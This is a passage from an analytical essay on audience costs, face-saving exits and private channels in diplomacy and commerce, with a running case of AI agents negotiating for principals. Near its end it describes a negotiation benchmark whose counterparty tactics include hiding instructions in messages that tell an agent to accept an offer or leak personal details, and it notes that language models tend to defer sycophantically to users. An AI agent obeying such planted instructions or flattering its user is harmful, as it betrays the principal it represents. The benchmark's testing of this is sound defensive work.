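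A dictator can prevent this by watching his colleagues, punishing critics and appointing people who would fall with him. Saddam Hussein and Kim Il Sung filled high offices with relatives and loyal associates. In such regimes, insiders who want a new leader are afraid to say so, and nobody wants to move against him alone. Weeks sorted autocracies by whether insiders could act together, and found that democracies were no better than most of them at signalling resolve. Democracies did have an advantage over regimes built around one person and over certain monarchies. They also had one over unstable regimes and new democracies, where outsiders can't tell whether anybody could remove the leader. Audience costs may therefore depend more on a few people who can dismiss the negotiator than on a large public that would like to but can't. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to apply the theory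 to a chief executive and a board.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether people in a threatened country expect the leader making the threat to face audience costs. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a dispute in 2035 over an American military base. Some read that the rival country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that he made no threat. The researchers asked whether the rival country's people would approve of how their leader handled the dispute. Expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

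The drop was 27.1 points when the rival was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, which is not a significant difference. The type of rival did not matter for belief in the threat either. Before they learned how the story ended, respondents who read about a threat were more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship. Takei and colleagues infer that leaders of both kinds can commit themselves by making a public threat.

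The respondents were ordinary Americans, however, and Khrushchev's misreading of Kennedy was a ruler's mistake. They may also have believed the threat for reasons that had nothing to do with the leader's public. And the survey question covered only whether a dictator's subjects would disapprove of him, not whether they could do anything about it, which is the subject of Weeks's argument.

### Why a shortage of punished bluffers proves less than it seems to

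Defenders of audience costs have a good reply to the historians. A leader who expects severe punishment for backing down will avoid making a threat that she might have to drop. The leaders who do back down will mostly be those who expected little punishment, so their cases will make audience costs look small.

The territorial dispute shows how large this effect could be. When the other side yielded to a fifth of threats, a leader who didn't want to fight would bluff only if her audience cost was below 25. If leaders' audience costs were spread evenly between 0 and 50, a historian who measured exactly how much each retreating leader suffered would find an average of 12.5. The true average would be 25, but the half of leaders with costs above 25 would never bluff, so they would be missing from the sample. If every leader's audience cost were above 50, there would be no retreats to study.

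Cases also go missing because, as Takei and colleagues point out, an opponent who knows that a leader has high audience costs may concede before there is any crisis. Disputes serious enough to interest historians will therefore tend to be those in which the threatener's audience costs looked low. That could explain why Snyder and Borghard, and Trachtenberg, found so little evidence of them. It also weakens the result from Downes and Sechser, since a concession made before anyone issues a threat does not count as a successful threat.

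This reply, if pushed far enough, makes the theory impossible to disprove. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco note that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science, because costs large enough to observe would stop leaders from ever incurring them. But the reply does have some testable implications. If fear of punishment keeps leaders from bluffing, they should mention that fear when they privately discuss what to say in public. Schultz recommended looking for such evidence, and Snyder and Borghard did roughly that. They agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but in the records they read, the main reason was that an empty threat is bad policy. This is fairly strong evidence against the theory's larger claims, though leaders may be reluctant to tell their advisers that they fear losing office.

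Survey experiments avoid the problem because researchers randomly assign whether a leader backs down, instead of leaving that choice to a prudent leader. They can show how people react to a bluff that no sensible president would have tried, but not how the same people would behave in a real crisis they had followed for weeks.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco try to estimate audience costs without needing to observe any leader being punished. They use a statistical model to infer what audience costs would explain the pattern of disputes between two countries, given that each government anticipates what the other will do. The estimates vary with press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing a country's leader, and whether the two countries are long-standing rivals. These are plausible influences, and the estimates would be less credible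 if they did not vary with them. But the method depends on leaders reasoning as the model assumes. If governments with a free press are cautious for some other reason, the estimates could wrongly attribute that caution to fear of an audience.

### The loss of trust abroad

A leader who breaks her word may also lose credibility with other governments, even if her own voters don't care. Takei's 2025 experiment measured this loss of credibility for promises of peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup could be seen as a departure from the country's earlier commitment to peaceful development (China) or military restraint (Japan). All then said how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

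For China, the reminder lowered the share of respondents who thought they would believe them by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, although a finer four-point scale showed a small drop, from 3.07 to 2.91. Takei had expected the difference. People tend to explain a rival's bad behaviour by its character and an ally's by its circumstances, and Americans may have seen a stronger Japan as good for their own security. Respondents were still willing to cooperate on shared concerns with a country they distrusted.

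The buyer of the machine also has two audiences, his colleagues and the seller. If he quietly pays more than his "final" 75, the seller will know even if his colleagues never find out. If Takei's result carries over to commerce, a supplier who already regards the buyer as an adversary will lower its opinion of him more than one who considers him a partner.

### How large a cost would have to be

The surveys leave little doubt that many people disapprove of an empty threat when a researcher describes one to them. It is much less clear whether this disapproval is large enough to change what a leader does. A leader cares about a fall in approval mainly because she might lose her job as a result, and the fall alone doesn't mean she will.

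Suppose that staying in office is worth 200 to a leader, on the scale where the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost her country 30. If backing down reduces her chance of staying in office by 5 percentage points, her audience cost is 10. In the model, her threats then succeed about 9 percent of the time. To commit her to carrying out a threat, backing down would have to reduce her chance by more than 15 points. A survey showing that approval falls by 25 or 30 points doesn't establish whether the real reduction in her chance is closer to 5 points or 15. Respondents answer minutes after reading about a single event, while voters may have months to forget it and many other things to judge her on. Some of the fall in approval may also be punishment for belligerence, which she would face even if she didn't back down.

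The usual experiment also makes a different comparison from the one that matters for the theory of lock-in. Tomz compared a president who backed down with one who had stayed out, but a leader who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting. Voters might dislike a retreat but dislike a costly war even more. Trager's finding is more relevant to this choice. In some circumstances, a president could lose so much support by backing down that he would prefer to fight a war he would not win.

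Audience costs look weakest when the stakes are very high. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a public promise of such restraint to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. The gains from breaking the promise might also look so large that only a penalty far bigger than ordinary audience costs would make it credible.

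Snyder and Borghard's subtitle describes the penalty for an empty threat as "a penny, not a pound". That seems about right for most international crises, though the retreats that audiences would have punished most may never have happened. Even a small penalty can decide a close choice, and close choices are probably more common in commerce than between peace and war. But the evidence on these penalties comes almost entirely from voters judging politicians, and a board is probably more interested in the price of a deal than in whether its chief executive stuck to his final offer.

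## Face-saving exits and whether an AI agent can supply one

A face-saving exit is any way of backing down that reduces the loss of standing. For example, a leader who explains her decision well can avoid much of the penalty her audience would otherwise impose. Leaders and negotiators have long used such exits, and researchers have measured how well several of them work. AI agents may provide another, since a principal can say that the agent went too far or that it advised backing down.

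### What people give up to avoid looking weak

The sociologist Goffman defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the position he seems to take in an encounter (*Interaction Ritual*, 1967; essay first published in 1955). Other people plan their responses around that position, so he is more or less committed to it. When the buyer of the machine calls 75 his final offer, he claims to be someone who means what he says. If he then pays 80, he loses face. A representative also risks the face of the people he represents, because a negotiator who looks foolish makes his firm look foolish.

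Goffman's essay explains that if someone warns another person to stop and then does nothing when the warning is ignored, everyone can see that it was a bluff. The person who gave the warning can save face by retaliating violently or leaving in a huff, but either usually has serious consequences for everyone concerned. People have familiar ways of avoiding such scenes. An offender can apologise, or explain that he meant no harm, was joking or was acting on someone else's orders. Neighbours who have quarrelled can let a third neighbour arrange the reconciliation, so that neither has to take the first step.

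In laboratory experiments, people have sacrificed their own earnings to save face. Johnson's *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* describes a 1968 study by Bert Brown in which an accomplice of the experimenter systematically exploited the participants. An audience then told some participants that they looked foolish and weak, and told others that they looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate, and did so more severely, even though retaliating cost them money. Both groups had been exploited to a similar degree, so the audience's remarks seem to have caused the difference.

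Johnson's own 1971 experiment tested how people respond to a threat. Twenty male students each played the leader of a country and chose between goals worth 3,000, 1,000 and 300 points, which Johnson converted into money. Each student's opponent, again an accomplice, sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went for the most valuable goal. A student who obeyed could collect 1,000 points, because the accomplice always went for the top prize. A student who disobeyed could at best break even if the accomplice carried out the threat. Half the students played in front of a male observer and half in front of an attractive woman, whom Johnson expected to make them more concerned about the impression they made.

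With the man watching, nine of the ten students obeyed at once and the other gave way later. With the woman watching, two obeyed at once, four gave way later and four never did. The students in this group also thought it less important to avoid the fine and saw their opponent as less greedy. Johnson infers that they took the threat as a personal attack rather than a move in a game about money. The groups were tiny, and a finance director may not behave like young men who are showing off. But the result suggests that the side receiving a threat also has face to save, which audience-cost models mostly leave out. A public threat may be more believable than a private one but also harder to give in to.

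An outsider can make giving in less humiliating. Johnson and Dean Pruitt found in 1970 that the need to save face made two bargainers less likely to reach an acceptable agreement unless a third party intervened. A bargainer who accepts a mediator's figure is agreeing to a reasonable proposal rather than giving in to an opponent, as they would be if they had volunteered the same figure.

The American government considered an exit of this kind during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy was willing to remove American missiles from Turkey in return for the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, but not if it looked like a concession to Soviet pressure. According to Gottfried and Trager's *A Preference for War*, his administration would have made the trade publicly if its private offer had failed, provided that the UN Secretary-General proposed it.

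Expecting a mediator can also delay concessions. Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, told some bargainers to expect a mediator, an arbitrator or someone who would choose between the two sides' proposals, and told others to expect nobody. Among bargainers with a strong need to save face, those who expected nobody were more conciliatory. Perhaps the others saw no reason to concede before someone arrived who could help them save face. A principal who plans to blame an AI agent for any eventual concession might hold out longer for the same reason.

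### New information and milder measures

A leader who backs down can say that the facts have changed. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this excuse in 2012 with a scenario much like Tomz's. Levy and colleagues report that 33 percent of respondents approved of a president who never entered the conflict, and 39 percent approved of one who threatened to intervene and then backed down, citing new information. The difference is not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the usual penalty for backing down.

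Levy and colleagues used the same excuse in their 2014 experiment and got a stronger result:

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% |
| Threatened to intervene, then backed down without explanation | 29% |
| Threatened to intervene, then backed down after new information | 65% |

Making a threat and dropping it for a good reason was thus 14 points more popular than never making it. The new information was intelligence that intervening was not in the national interest, plus military experts' agreement that the country should stay out. In a follow-up survey, each reduced the penalty on its own, and the intelligence reduced it slightly more. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment and again found a penalty for an unexplained retreat, so that result also looks reliable.

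A leader who drops a threat probably has to give the reason herself. Respondents who heard no explanation were 8 percentage points less likely to think the president had received new information when he had dropped a threat than when he had broken a promise to stay out.

The excuse is most likely to work under this design, because the researchers presented the new information as a fact, while a real opposition party would dispute it. But vaguer justifications also help. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition, found that both Donald Trump and Barack Obama could reduce their audience costs by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Democrats accepted this justification even from Trump, whose credibility they doubted.

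A leader can also take a milder action than the one she threatened. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) found that a leader who threatens military force but imposes sanctions instead can face a lower audience cost than one who does nothing. Similarly, a firm that has threatened to end a supplier's contract could reduce its order instead. The milder action has to do the other side some harm, or the audience will see it as backing down.

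### Fair terms and hostile words

People also find it easier to accept a compromise that looks fair. In 2012, Gottfried and Trager asked 2,500 American adults about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. In most versions, the two countries settled peacefully, and the researchers randomly varied the American share from nothing to everything in steps of 10 percent. Approval of the president was 29 percent when the United States got nothing and 80 percent when it got half, then declined to 66 percent as the American share rose further. Going from 40 to 50 percent of the territory raised approval by 29 points, but approval differed little between getting nothing and getting 30 percent.

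This experiment suggests that an opponent who wants to help a leader retreat should offer her an even split if it can, because an offer of 40 percent concedes nearly as much territory and gives her far less political cover. The experiment does not measure the audience cost of retreating from all of the territory to half, because the president in it had not publicly demanded all of it.

Whether a split looks even depends on what the audience can see. Suppose the seller of the machine has asked for 85 and the buyer has said he won't go above 75. His colleagues might forgive a price of 80 because it is halfway between the two. That price also happens to divide the gain from the sale equally, but they can't know this because the seller hasn't revealed her reservation value of 60. If she had asked for 95, the halfway point would have been 85. Each side therefore has a reason to open with an extreme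 demand, which moves the price that looks fair in its favour.

Gottfried and Trager also varied what the Russian leader said. He either called for negotiations or said the area was Russia's by right and threatened to enforce that right on the battlefield. The hostile statement lowered approval from 38.2 to 31.5 percent for settlements that gave the United States less than half, and raised approval of a successful war from 28 to 46 percent, although the war killed about 1,500 service members on each side.

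Suppose Russia offers a fifth of the territory. After the hostile statement, the president would expect to be more popular if he went to war than if he accepted, provided he had at least a 40 percent chance of winning. After the moderate statement, war would be less popular than any settlement, however likely victory was. A negotiator who uses hostile language can therefore make it politically impossible for the other side to accept an offer that would otherwise have been good enough. That is a reason to be wary of telling an AI agent to bargain aggressively, particularly as Project Deal participants who did so gained little.

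The other side can also make retreat easier. When an opponent has made a public commitment and would face audience costs for conceding, a state can issue a counterthreat, offer reassurance or frame the concession as the right thing to do. Experiments in *Untying Hands* showed that these strategies can reduce both the audience costs and the perceived damage to the opponent's reputation. The result for counterthreats is hard to reconcile with Gottfried and Trager's. Perhaps a counterthreat gives the public a good reason to retreat when its leader has already gone too far, but makes an ordinary compromise feel like surrender. Reassurance seems safer when a negotiator does not know which situation she is in.

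### Threats that leave room to retreat

A leader can also prepare an exit by being vague about what she will do. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The “Commitment Trap” Revisited*, tested whether vague nuclear threats commit an American president to using nuclear weapons. About 1,000 Americans read a scenario in which North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. In one version the president made no threat, in another he promised an overwhelming response and said all military options were on the table, and in a third he explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

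When he used conventional weapons, the vague threat did not detectably lower his approval compared with making no threat, but the explicit threat did. In that version he dropped the nuclear threat but still carried out a military strike, so a milder measure does not always restore lost approval.

After a vague threat, respondents also disapproved more of a nuclear strike than of a conventional one. Backing down was therefore more popular than carrying out the threat, so voters gave the leader no reason to feel bound to carry it out. Leaders might still feel bound if they wrongly expect voters to punish them for backing down, or if they worry more about their allies than about voters.

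Vague threats may be somewhat more credible than they seem. In a separate survey, Smetana and colleagues found that people thought nuclear use only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and the difference was not significant. An opponent who thinks the same way would take the vague threat seriously. But an opponent who has read Fearon would not treat it as evidence that the president will stand firm, because the president loses nothing by retreating.

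### Blaming the agent or citing its advice

A principal whose AI agent has made a threat could drop the threat by saying that the agent exceeded its mandate. That works only if the audience believes the principal never wanted the threat. If she made the demand herself, she could say that the agent recommended dropping it, but then the audience has to think the agent's advice is worth following.

Experiments with human intermediaries suggest that blame can shift from a principal to a delegate. In a 2012 study by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one player could divide 20 points equally among himself, a delegate and two recipients, or give himself and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. He could also let the delegate choose. One of the recipients could then pay to reduce the other players' earnings. When the delegate chose the unequal split, recipients mostly punished the delegate.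 They punished the player who had delegated the decision much less than they punished players who had chosen the unequal split themselves.

The delegate in this experiment was a person with a free choice and earnings to lose. Nobody can reduce an AI agent's earnings, so people who want to punish someone may turn back to the principal. *Echo Systems and the Consequence Boundary* (LaPosta, 2026) describes "liability snapback", in which people rely on a persuasive system, harm follows and humans end up answerable for behaviour they cannot explain. LaPosta argues that a system that bears no lasting consequences should not have irreversible authority unless a human controls the final approval.

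The principal also chose the agent, and may have chosen it for its toughness. In experiments that John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber published in 2010, people either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got much less when agents decided, often close to nothing. A principal could keep hiring agents who gave little away, without asking anyone to be selfish. An audience that understands this will be suspicious of a firm that deploys an aggressive agent and then says it is shocked by the agent's behaviour.

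Vague instructions make this sort of distance easier to create. Nils Köbis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal instead of telling the machine exactly what to do. A principal who tells her agent only to get the best price could later say, truthfully, that she never told it to threaten the supplier. But she could not truthfully say that it exceeded its mandate, because the mandate set no limits. She has a much better excuse if her instructions ruled out threats to cancel the contract and the transcript shows that the agent made one.

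These experiments show why a principal might want to hide behind a delegate, but not that voters or customers would excuse a principal whose AI agent had made a threat or a concession. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as open the more basic question of whether delegating to AI agents makes people more or less inclined to cooperate and be honest. A direct test could use Tomz's design, with a firm in place of the president. It would vary whether a person or an AI agent made the threat, and whether the firm then disowned it.

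An audience may believe a firm's excuse that it lost control of its software and still punish the firm for backing down. If Smith is right that voters punish a retreat because it suggests incompetence, the excuse gains the firm little, because losing control of its software also suggests incompetence. The first time, the excuse may do less damage than admitting to a bluff, but by the third time people will wonder why the firm still uses that agent.

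Some indirect evidence suggests that a principal could save face by citing the agent's advice. Expert agreement reduced the penalty for backing down in the survey by Levy and colleagues, and a mediator's intervention helped Pruitt and Johnson's bargainers. But unlike a mediator, the agent works for the principal. Li and Shi's work on sycophancy also suggests that language models tend to defer to their users. A principal who wants the agent to recommend backing down can probably get that advice by hinting at it, and colleagues who know this will not be persuaded. They might give the advice more weight if they had chosen the system themselves or could read the question she asked it.

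The advice would be most convincing if the agent had learned something during the talks. Suppose the buyer's agent obtains a service record showing that the machine has a new motor worth 10. The buyer can show his colleagues this record to explain why he is paying 80. It hardly matters that software found the record, because the buyer is relying on new information, the exit with the best experimental support.

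### What a principal can legally disown

Even if the buyer's colleagues accept his excuse, he may still owe the seller her money. In a well-known case about an AI system's statements, Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in 2022 after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.

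Air Canada tried a version of the excuse discussed above, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It replied that a chatbot is just a part of the airline's website, in a passage that Low (2024) considers central in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

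The decision has less bearing on negotiating agents than its fame might suggest. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case also concerned negligent misrepresentation, not a contract that software had negotiated. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently gave him inaccurate information, and that he lost money by relying on it. Two firms bargaining at arm's length may not owe each other the same duty. And an agent that a buyer rents from another company is not part of the buyer's own website, as Air Canada's chatbot was part of the airline's.

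Rules on automated contracting deal with negotiated agreements more directly. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did or the terms it reached. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. The model law attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

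The model law also has a provision on unexpected actions, under which the other party cannot rely on an action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. Suppose the buyer's agent has a private limit of 75. If it offers 8,000 for the machine, the seller ought to realise that something has gone wrong. An offer of 80 doesn't look odd, so under this rule the buyer probably has to pay. Human agents, too, can often bind a principal by exceeding a private limit that the other side had no reason to suspect.

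Threats are easier to disown than deals, because the law does more to hold principals to deals and usually lets them withdraw threats. If an agent threatens to cancel a supplier's contract, the buyer can write to say that nobody authorised the message. The supplier will normally have no claim unless it acted on a false statement by the agent.

### Why an agent that is easy to disown is hard to believe

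An exit helps a party that needs to retreat, but it weakens the party's threats if the other side expects it. In the territorial dispute, the threats of a state with an audience cost of 25 succeeded 20 percent of the time. Suppose the state's AI agent makes the threats, and with probability *d* the public will accept the excuse that the agent exceeded its mandate. If the excuse removes the whole penalty, the expected audience cost falls to 25(1 − *d*). The opponent knows this, so the state's threats succeed less often.

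Offers become less valuable too. Suppose the seller of the machine has to turn down the dealer's 60 to accept an offer from the buyer's agent. If the buyer then disowns the agent and escapes the deal, she can get only 40 elsewhere. With the same chance *d* that he escapes, she should accept a price *p* only if

*p*(1 − *d*) + 40*d* ≥ 60.

| Chance *d* that disowning the agent works | Share of the state's threats that succeed | Lowest price the seller should accept |
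|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60 |
| 25% | 16% | 67 |
| 50% | 11% | 80 |
| 75% | 6% | 120 |

At a 75 percent chance, there is no sale, because the machine is worth only 100 to the buyer. He would be better off if he could not disown his agent at all.

The table uses the same *d* for the public and for the seller, but a principal may satisfy one and not the other. The buyer's agent might pay 80, and the buyer might tell his colleagues that it ignored his limit. He then loses less standing than if he had agreed to 80 himself. The law still makes him pay, so the seller has no reason to distrust the offer. (If the excuse is false, the buyer is also deceiving his colleagues.) This is probably the most useful kind of exit an AI agent can supply, because it lets a principal give ground without making his offers less reliable.

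Threats don't allow this separation, because an excuse that makes backing down less painful also makes the threat less believable. The size of this effect depends on how often the excuse is available. Suppose agents actually exceed their mandates in 5 percent of cases, and the public accepts the excuse only when the mandate and transcript support it. The expected audience cost is then 23.75, and threats still succeed 19 percent of the time. If the principal can use the excuse whenever she likes and it works half the time, the success rate is 11 percent. She may therefore do better if an auditor keeps the records, even though she could then no longer blame the agent for a threat she had authorised.

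## Private channels and what they require of an AI agent

An excuse helps a negotiator whose audience has already seen a retreat. A private channel, meaning an exchange that the parties' audiences cannot observe at the time, can keep them from seeing the retreat. In Fearon's model, private channels are poorly suited to threats because a sender faces no audience cost for dropping a threat that nobody else heard. Yet diplomats, lawyers and purchasing managers often make threats in private.

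### Why a weaker threat can get more

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) explains this by assuming that the target of the threat has an audience too. A public threat is easier to believe, but the target's leader finds it harder to give in because their own public punishes them for doing so.

Suppose a state demands a strip of land from its neighbour. The neighbour would lose 50 in a conflict and 40 by handing over the land, plus another 20 in humiliation if its public saw the government give in to a threat. The demanding state announces its demand on television, and would lose so much by retreating that the neighbour is certain it would fight. The neighbour still refuses, because it would lose 60 by yielding and only 50 in a conflict.

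Now suppose the demand arrives in a sealed letter, and the neighbour thinks there is a chance *p* that the sender is serious. By refusing, the neighbour loses 50 if the sender is serious and nothing if the sender is bluffing, an average loss of 50*p*. By yielding quietly, it loses 40. The neighbour therefore yields if 50*p* is more than 40, which means *p* is above 0.8. The letter can succeed where a fully believed public threat failed, as long as fewer than one in five such letters are bluffs.

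Secrecy doesn't always help. If the humiliation added only 5 to the neighbour's loss, yielding in public would mean a loss of 45, and the televised demand would work, while a private demand that the neighbour believed with probability 0.7 would fail. In this example, the public demand fails only when the humiliation adds more than 10, so a private threat is most useful against a target whose own backers are unforgiving.

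Private threats also work only if something keeps *p* above 0.8. If a private bluff carried no risk, every state would try one, and the neighbour would yield only if it already thought that more than four in five of them would really fight. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that private bluffs do carry a risk, because a threat changes what the other state thinks of the sender's intentions, and the damage can spread to parts of the relationship unrelated to the dispute. A state that cares little about the issue therefore has a reason to keep quiet. A buyer who privately threatens to drop a supplier runs a similar risk, since the supplier may start looking for other customers.

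Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over the Alaska-Canada boundary. In 1903, Theodore Roosevelt let the British government know privately that he would have the line drawn by force if an arbitration tribunal failed to settle it. The British member of the tribunal sided with the three Americans, and the two Canadians refused to sign the decision. But Britain had other reasons to want good relations with the United States, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed.

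### Do officials believe what they hear in private?

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used statistical text analysis to study more than 18,000 declassified American documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. State Department papers recorded what Soviet officials said in private, and reports from a broadcast-monitoring service recorded what they said in public. White House papers showed how American leaders judged Soviet resolve. The study found that private statements affected those judgements more than public ones did, and that Soviet actions affected them more than either.

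Min explains that private statements are rare, precise and meant for a single audience, so officials are less likely to ignore or misread them. This is good evidence that private statements can matter, but it comes from one crisis and one government's reading of another. It also concerns what the White House believed, which may not have been true.

A survey experiment with 1,203 Americans, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), points mildly the other way. Public and private threats both made a leader seem more willing to fight, but public threats did so slightly more. The two results may be compatible, because a public threat in a survey can't get lost among hundreds of other speeches, as it could in the White House in 1961.

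If private messages are informative partly because they are rare, AI agents could make them less informative. An agent can easily send fifty private "final" offers in an afternoon, and a counterparty who receives that many will probably stop reading them closely.

### The missile trade of October 1962

The best-known private channel of the Cold War opened late on 27 October 1962, when Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. President Kennedy had already publicly demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Dobrynin told Moscow that Robert Kennedy had said his government was determined to get rid of the bases, and would bomb them in the extreme case (*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, 1962). Robert Kennedy offered to end the naval blockade and to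 promise not to invade Cuba if the bases were removed.

Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy replied that if they were the only obstacle, the president could deal with it, but he would need four or five months and "can't say anything public". Kennedy said that NATO had formally approved the missiles and that announcing a decision to withdraw them now would tear the alliance apart. Only two or three people in Washington besides the two brothers knew about the offer. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, and took care to call this a request, not an ultimatum.

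Khrushchev accepted the next day. In a private letter quoted in The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, he told Kennedy that he understood "the delicacy involved for you in an open consideration" of the Turkish bases. He evidently knew that Kennedy had some audience to fear, though not necessarily a domestic one. Robert Kennedy had just explained the problem to Dobrynin in terms of NATO rather than voters.

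The episode fits Kurizaki's argument only in part. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles publicly, so secrecy did not spare him that humiliation. It may even have made the humiliation worse, since he could not tell the public what he had received in return. It did protect Kennedy, who appeared to stand firm while making a concession over Turkey. The crisis therefore supports the claim that private channels make concessions easier more than the claim that they make threats work. Even the first claim is uncertain, because fear of an American attack alone might have persuaded Khrushchev.

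Khrushchev tried to put the secret understanding in writing, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back on 30 October. Dobrynin (1962) reports in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* that Kennedy was worried about "where and when such letters can surface" and said that publication could do irreparable harm to his career. Kennedy instead gave his word, named two officials who could confirm the understanding, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some troops from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought that refusing would only weaken the promise.

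The United States then had to remove the missiles without seeming to have traded them. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Washington also withdrew its missiles from Italy, which had not come up in the meeting, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous. It told both allies that it was modernizing their defences by replacing the missiles with submarine patrols. The Air Force dismantled the missiles without its leaders knowing about the deal. The last missile in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, almost six months after the meeting. Former officials kept insisting that Robert Kennedy had given only an informal assurance, and the first authoritative American admission of a deal came in January 1989.

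### Negotiators who have nobody to impress

Secrecy also changes how representatives bargain when neither side is threatening the other. In the model in *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004), constituents are unsure whether their representative is serving them faithfully. If they are watching, he can show his loyalty by taking a hard line, even when he knows a compromise would be better for them. This makes the talks more likely to break down. Behind closed doors he has less reason to posture, but his constituents find it harder to hold him to account. Stasavage finds support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes about whether parliaments should publish their debates, and in the argument over whether to open up meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers.

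Fingleton and Raith, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, reach a similar result by assuming that principals doubt their agents' skill at working out what the opponent wants. To hide their weakness, less skilled agents bargain more aggressively when principals can watch the talks than when principals see only the final deal.

An AI agent has no career to protect, so neither argument applies to it directly, but the company selling it has a reputation. If customers read the transcripts, the company may find that an agent that sounds tough sells better than one that quietly gets good terms.

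### When private reassurance beats a public pledge

Parties also use private channels to persuade each other that they mean no harm. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, model two groups that meet again and again, with new representatives each time. A representative remembers only whether the last opponent seemed peaceful, and sometimes gets this wrong. At each meeting, both sides choose between peace and conflict. Mutual peace is worth 1 to each and mutual conflict is worth 0. Attacking a peaceful opponent gains *g*, which is less than 1, and staying peaceful while the opponent attacks costs *ℓ*. A peaceable side therefore chooses peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is at least

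*ℓ* / (1 + *ℓ* − *g*).

If *g* is 0.5 and *ℓ* is 1, it needs to be two-thirds sure. Its caution is reasonable because some groups in the model always attack.

Before the two sides choose, one of them can pay to send a private message of reassurance. If the message is too cheap, hostile groups send it as well, and if it is too expensive, nobody does. At prices in between, peaceful groups sometimes send it, but only after an encounter that alarmed them. These messages make conflict less likely to begin but don't help end one that has already started. A conflict stops only when somebody mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens in a tenth of meetings, the average conflict lasts ten meetings.

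A small chance that the message will leak changes the long-run outcome. If a successful reassurance becomes public, later representatives can take it as a sign that peace is possible and stay at peace permanently, which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call a peace trap. A leaked failure can create a conflict trap, with permanent distrust, and can also make conflicts last longer. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov conclude that a public pledge is better if audiences will forgive the other side after one visible success, and that a private message is better otherwise.

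That condition is hard to check in advance. Two firms in a long patent dispute might know that their investors would welcome any sign of a settlement, in which case they should announce their talks. But governments with a history of violence between them can rarely count on their publics to welcome talks. The exact results also depend on representatives remembering only a single encounter, whereas software may keep a record of every one.

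### Can an AI agent keep its principal's limit secret?

A private channel does more harm than good if an AI agent reveals its principal's limit, because the counterparty learns how far the principal will retreat before offering anything in return. Liu's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, measures how often agents reveal this limit. Its 1,764 scenarios combine 252 situations with seven tactics the counterparty might use. These include inventing a deadline or company rule, and hiding an instruction in a message that tells the agent to accept the offer or reveal personal details.

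Liu took the duties that the agents should meet from the law on human agents:

- Loyalty: never accept terms worse than the principal's limit.
- Obedience: stay within the mandate, and ask for approval where it requires this.
- Confidentiality: keep the limit secret, along with sensitive facts and weaknesses such as a deadline.
- Candor: make no false factual claims on the principal's behalf. Liu also records whether agents report offers to the principal accurately.
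- Diligence: use the available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

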